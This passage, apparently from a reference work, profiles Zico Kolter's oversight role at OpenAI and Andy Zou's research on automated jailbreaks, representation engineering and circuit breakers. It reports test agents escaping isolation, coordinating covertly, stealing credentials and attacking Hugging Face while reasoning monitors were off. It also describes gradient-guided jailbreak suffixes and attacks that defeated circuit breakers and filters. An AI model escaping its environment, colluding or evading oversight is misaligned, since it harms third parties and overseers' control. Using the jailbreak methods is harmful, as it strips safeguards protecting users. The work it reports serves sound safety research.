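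His position became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission written into its charter. The attorneys general of Delaware and California each set conditions for not opposing the change.

The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) keeps the Safety and Security Committee in the nonprofit and names Kolter as its chair. The committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. The agreement also calls for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On those questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

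Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board and is not allowed to be a director of the company. Under the terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), he can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and the company must give him the same information as its directors. Every other nonprofit director also sat on the company's board, so the two states required that at least one more director serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year.

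Critics doubted that these powers would have much effect. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI had not answered questions about what would protect the nonprofit's independence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic if the committee could hire staff and play a strong role, and that Kolter seemed "a good choice".

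Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever delayed a release, but he answered that question under oath in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. In testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics that includes Calvin, he said the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for more information had also delayed other models, and that the company had not resisted. This is real evidence against Weissman's charge, though it leaves out which models were delayed, for how long and why.

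### After the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain, citing OpenAI's technical report and an outside investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages and around 700 of them took part in the attack. They stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were responsible.

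One warning had come on 27 June, when OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that it did not need to stop. Another came on 4 July, when the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. The software that monitors models' written reasoning was not running on the tests.

It is not publicly known whether Kolter's committee knew about any of this before the attack. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by early September, and OpenAI did not respond to a question about his view of its approach to safety, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. The same article says the committee has the final say on releases, including the release of Astra,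 which OpenAI had deployed the week before. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79* that members of Congress had demanded urgent action to find out what happened.

The attack began inside OpenAI, during tests of an unreleased model. The committee's power to halt releases does little about such an attack unless it also watches internal testing. Its remit covers model development as well as deployment, so it could ask about such tests, but its members are part-time directors. Calvin's optimism had depended on the nonprofit having staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign of any.

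Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, joined the committee on 9 September, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both the Foundation's and the company's boards, but according to the Foundation's announcement he is only a non-voting observer at the company. This arrangement appears to satisfy the states' demand for a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. Both accounts name Kolter as the committee's chair.

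In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on course to make that risk acceptable. He was encouraged that the committee's other members took it seriously, but wanted outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they could verify.

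### Overseeing a customer

Kolter helps oversee safety at OpenAI, and he co-founded Gray Swan, which has OpenAI as a customer and publishes test results on OpenAI's models. In principle, this could make him more lenient towards OpenAI, or make Gray Swan more lenient when it tests OpenAI's models. No public evidence shows that either has happened. Kolter lists both positions on his website.

The California agreement requires OpenAI to have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies. Its rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions explicitly covers the committee's work. Read literally, that rule excludes all other interests, including Gray Swan's. Gray Swan has its own written conflict-of-interest policy.

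Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not published the details of its policy. The group also worries about conflicts elsewhere on the board, and singles out two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, because they run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. OpenAI is itself a customer of Gray Swan, the company Kolter co-founded. The agreement requires a majority of independent directors only on the board of OpenAI's for-profit company, so the requirement does not cover him.

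There is no public rule on whether Kolter steps aside when OpenAI decides to hire Gray Swan, or when the committee relies on Gray Swan's tests to judge a model. The Foundation did publish a recusal for Christiano, who also advises the US government's AI testing centre. In his government role, he will take no part in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations. A similar statement about Kolter and Gray Swan would answer most of the question. Calvin's assessment suggests that the expertise that creates the overlap is also a reason to want Kolter in the post.

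### His views on risk

Kolter thinks a safety committee should consider a wide range of risks. "We're not just talking about existential concerns here," he told O'Brien. His examples included the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the effect of chatbots on people's mental health. He also asked whether models make malicious users much more capable of designing biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, a problem he thinks has no real equivalent in traditional security.

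Another of his examples was an agent that reads malicious text on the internet and accidentally leaks data. This is indirect prompt injection, which Gray Swan tests for. The attack on Hugging Face was a different kind of failure, because the agents broke out during OpenAI's own tests without hidden instructions from an outsider.

Loss of control came up in *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* (Kolter, 2025), a February conversation with the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, published by the research group FAR.AI. They discussed building AI to solve human problems instead of pursuing autonomous general intelligence, and how much security such a powerful system would need. FAR.AI's summary attributes these ideas to them jointly, so it is weak evidence of Kolter's own views on autonomy.

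Kolter, who had followed OpenAI since its launch party in 2015, told O'Brien that very few people, even among those working deeply in machine learning, had anticipated how fast AI's capabilities and risks would grow.

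## Andy Zou: attacks on language models and methods that work on their internal representations

Andy Zou is the first author of the founders' 2023 paper on automated jailbreaks. He then turned to methods that work on a model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers that encode what the network is processing. Kolter and Fredrikson co-wrote the main papers in both lines of research.

### Education and early tests

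Zou earned his bachelor's and master's degrees at the University of California, Berkeley, where Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt advised him, and then moved to Carnegie Mellon for a doctorate in computer science. He appears not to have finished it by the end of 2025. A November 2025 copy of his home page lists him as a doctoral student, as does a December copy of his mentor profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The home page may be out of date, however, because its latest news item is from 2023.

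Much of his early work was on tests for AI models. He co-authored MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which tests knowledge and problem solving in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history and law. In 2022 he and his co-authors turned thousands of questions from forecasting tournaments into a test of prediction. The language models of the time did far worse on it than human experts, although larger models did better than smaller ones.

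MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether agents behave badly when doing so raises their score. It consists of 134 text-based choose-your-own-adventure games, with labels for harmful behaviour such as seeking power or breaking ethical rules. Zou and his co-authors found some tension between scoring highly and behaving well, but they could steer agents towards less harmful choices.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, co-wrote all three tests, and by 2023 Zou listed the Center as one of his affiliations. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a profile of him titled *Andy Zou*. In it, Zou says he wants to fix short-term problems such as unreliable self-driving cars and factual errors in generated text, but that they are not the only risks that need attention.

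### The 2023 jailbreak paper

Before 2023, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand, and each tended to work only in particular circumstances. Automatic search had rarely worked well, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount to see whether it helps, as they can with a pixel in an image.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) succeeded in automating the search for text that, when added to a harmful request, makes a language model less likely to refuse. They ran the search on open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, and guided it with gradients, which measure how a small change in a model's input would affect its output. The same text worked with many different requests. On 100 requests not used in the search, it succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna, a small open model, and 84% of the time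 against Meta's Llama 2.

The researchers then tried text they had found on open models against closed ones, using 388 new requests.

| Model (2023 version) | Harmful request alone | With the added text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 66.0% |

In the right-hand column, a request counts as a success if any of several texts worked. No single text had a success rate above 34.5% against GPT-4. The standard was also more lenient for PaLM 2 than for the other models, because its answers varied and the researchers checked eight of them for each request.

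The attack transferred surprisingly well, given that the researchers had no access to the closed models' internals and that these models differed from Vicuna in size, training and how they split text into pieces. Zou and colleagues suggested that it did well against OpenAI's models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. That can't be the whole explanation, since Claude 1 was about as vulnerable as GPT-4. The result meant that a company could keep its model's internals secret and still be vulnerable to attacks developed on a freely available model.

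Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. The models in the table are long out of date, and automatic attacks of this kind later proved less powerful than the 2023 results suggested. In 2025, two of the paper's co-authors, Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, wrote with other colleagues in *The Attacker Moves Second* that existing automatic attacks were slow and expensive, and that expert humans routinely did better.

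Researchers had worked for years on defences against adversarial images, yet developers almost never used the best ones, including certified methods that Kolter and Fredrikson had helped to create. Those methods were slow, made models less accurate and usually covered only a narrow set of attacks. In the 2023 paper, Zou and colleagues expected that patching finished language models might also produce defences that developers rarely used, and called for alternatives.

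### Reading and steering a model from inside

Three months later, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) published *Representation Engineering*. Much research on the insides of neural networks is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what individual neurons do and how they connect into circuits. Zou and his colleagues instead started from the overall pattern of activity and looked for where a concept such as honesty shows up in it.

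To find a model's internal representation of honesty, they gave it the same true statements twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest, and recorded its internal activity each time. Because the statements were the same, subtracting one recording from the other removed most of the activity unrelated to honesty. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the direction along which these differences varied most. Between 5 and 128 examples were usually enough.

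Suppose *v* is that direction and *h* is the model's internal state at some point in a text. The dot product *v* · *h* is a score for how honest the state looks. Researchers can steer the model by adding a multiple of *v* to *h* or subtracting it. In an invented example with two numbers instead of thousands, *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and *h* is (2, 1), so the score is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Adding 2*v* changes the state to (3.2, 2.6) and raises the score to 4. Subtracting 2*v* from the original state lowers the score to 0.

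In one demonstration, a model correctly named Mount Everest as the highest mountain. After the researchers subtracted the honesty direction, it said the highest mountain was in the United States. Adding the direction made a model give the true answer even when the prompt told it to lie.

Steering is also a way to check the results of reading, because a direction can predict a concept very well without affecting what the model does. When Zou and colleagues looked for a direction that tracked how pleasant a situation was, the method with the most accurate predictions produced one that changed the model's behaviour little or not at all.

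They measured the effect on honesty with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Steering raised Llama 2's accuracy from 31.0% to 47.9% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 35.9% to 54.0% in the 13-billion-parameter model. These gains came from a version of the method that works out a new direction for every question, which more than triples the computing needed. With one fixed direction, as in the example above, the scores were 34.1% and 42.4%. Building the change into the model through extra training gave 42.3% and 47.5% and added almost no computing when the model runs.

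Zou and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the same test. Reading the models' internal states picked out the true answer much more often than the models did, and the researchers took this as evidence that models knowingly give false answers. For the largest model, this method got up to 69.8% right, compared with 29.9% under the standard scoring. But when the researchers asked that model to rate how true each answer was, it got 59.2% right. Most of the gap therefore depended on how they put the question, and the remaining 10 points or so are weak evidence of anything like deliberate lying.

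The same direction can serve as a lie detector. It distinguished honest from dishonest instructions in over 90% of held-out examples. In longer texts, it also reacted when a model merely discussed the consequences of lying. A similar detector for immorality reacted to the words "use the gun" in harmless passages. Zou and colleagues acknowledged that such a detector may not reliably track intent.

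They also tried steering on MACHIAVELLI, where pushing the smaller Llama 2 model away from immoral and power-seeking behaviour modestly lowered its immorality score, from 100.2 to 93.5, and its power score, from 106.2 to 100.0. Its reward in the games hardly changed, falling from 19.5 to 19.4.

### Circuit breakers

An attacker can word a harmful request in endless ways, but any answer has to come from the model's internal states. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reasoned that disrupting the states that lead to harmful answers would make the attacker's wording matter much less. They named the method after the switch that cuts off an electric current.

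Training uses two collections of text, one harmful and one ordinary, and a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. On harmful text, the new model pays a penalty whenever its internal state resembles the original's:

penalty = max(0, cos(*h*ₙₑᵥᵥ, *h*ₒₗ𝒹)).

Here cos is the cosine similarity of the two states, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A similarity of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.8. A similarity of 0 or −0.3 gives no penalty, so training does not push the states further apart once they are unrelated. On ordinary text, a second penalty applies to any distance between the model's new state and the old one. Training begins with all the weight on the first penalty and ends with equal weight on both.

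A model that already refuses harmful requests rarely enters the states that the researchers wanted to disrupt, so they removed the requests from some of the harmful examples and kept only the answers. They also included refusals in the ordinary collection so that the model would keep refusing normally.

Zou and colleagues tested two open models under nine kinds of attack and with no attack. On average, Mistral's rate of harmful answers fell from 76.7% to 9.8%, and Llama 3's from 38.1% to 3.8%. The success rate of Zou's 2023 attack against Mistral fell from 88.7% to 11.2%. That rate was slightly lower, at 7.8%, for a Mistral model that other researchers had trained specifically against the attack, but their model did much worse against most of the other attacks.

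With circuit breakers, scores on standard tests of ability, including MMLU, fell by less than 1%, but the models refused more ordinary requests. The refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral.

The method also reduced harmful actions by agents and helped a model that accepts images resist manipulation through altered ones. It worked best on kinds of harm that resembled its training examples, and the tests covered only single exchanges, not long conversations.

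The same paper reports tests of monitoring as an alternative to circuit breakers. A small classifier checked the model's internal states while the model wrote, and stopped the answer if they looked harmful. In five of the test conditions, the better of two such monitors cut Llama 3's average from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. However, the attackers in these tests did not know about the monitor and did not try to fool it.

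### Stronger attackers

Zou and colleagues wrote that their approach moved away from the usual "cat-and-mouse" contest between attackers and defenders. The first challenge came within weeks, when Schwinn and Geisler (2024) reached a 100% success rate against both models in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. The original paper had reported success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% for the same type of attack.

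This attack requires full access to the model, and both teams describe it as unrealistically strong for most purposes. Schwinn and Geisler consider it relevant mainly to open models. They also broke three models without circuit breakers in the same way, so the weakness was not unique to circuit breakers. But their result undermines the original claim that circuit breakers held up even against such an extreme attacker. Zou's team had published its code and models, and Schwinn and Geisler thanked the team for helping with the evaluation.

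In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues included circuit breakers among the 12 defences they attacked. They too reached a 100% success rate, on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that Zou helped create and his team had used in its own tests. This result is more damaging than Schwinn and Geisler's because it did not depend on the type of access they had used.

Nasr and colleagues blame the failure on training against a fixed set of known attacks, which leaves a model unprepared for new ones. That explanation fits some of the other defences better than it fits circuit breakers, which train a model on harmful answers rather than on attacks. Zou's team had presented this as the method's main advantage, but any advantage it gave was not enough to stop an attacker who adapted to the defence.

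The study did not measure how much effort an attack takes, so circuit breakers may still make a model considerably harder to break. A contest that Gray Swan held in late 2024 provides some evidence that they do. Participants tried to jailbreak 25 anonymous models and, according to Zou, succeeded with 23. The other two were Gray Swan prototypes that used circuit breakers among other defences. The result doesn't show how much of the protection came from circuit breakers, and Gray Swan ran the contest that its own models won, but hiding the models' identities removed one obvious source of bias.

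Research on representations had meanwhile become its own field. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) divides it into reading and control, as Zou and his co-authors had in 2023. The main open question about monitoring internal states is how well it works against an attacker who knows about it. Nasr and colleagues got past three of the four text filters they tested more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. These figures don't carry over directly to monitors that read internal states, but such monitors are also trained classifiers, and attackers can look for inputs that fool them.

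### Zou's view of what is possible

By April 2025, Zou was more cautious in his writing about circuit breakers, which he had earlier presented as a possible end to the contest with attackers. In an article for AI Frontiers, he and Jason Hausenloy discuss the state of the field under the heading "A Perpetual Race". They write that perfect robustness is out of reach and "might prove impossible", and they present circuit breakers as a useful addition to other safeguards.

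One of their examples is a set of filters that Anthropic placed around its Claude model. In Anthropic's automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In February 2025, the company invited the public to attack the system, which withstood attacks for several days before four people got through all eight levels. One of them found a jailbreak that worked on every question without changes.

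Zou and Hausenloy still think that developers can make closed models "meaningfully secure". A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter what goes in, watch the model's internal states and check what comes out. An attack that gets past one safeguard may fail at the next, and the company can ban users who keep trying. The company can only be so strict, because a model that refuses too much is of little use.

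They are far less hopeful about open models. Anyone who downloads one can attack it in private for as long as they like, remove its safeguards or retrain it to be more dangerous. They cite researchers who stripped the safeguards from Llama 2 for $200 while leaving its abilities intact. Here they concede most of what Schwinn and Geisler had shown, although the article does not mention their work. The article came out six months before Nasr and colleagues' study, which makes the case for closed models look weaker too, since one of the filters that failed was a commercial product from Google.

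Zou has a commercial interest in the argument for layers of protection, because Gray Swan sells them. The article discloses that he co-founded the company and that the Center for AI Safety, whose director co-wrote the circuit breakers paper, funds AI Frontiers.

The article's most pessimistic claim is that open models could make the security of closed ones pointless. Attackers can use open models to develop attacks that also work on closed ones, as Zou's 2023 paper had shown, or ask an unprotected open model for whatever a closed one refuses to provide. The second method works only if the open model is capable enough to help, so the strength of the argument depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.
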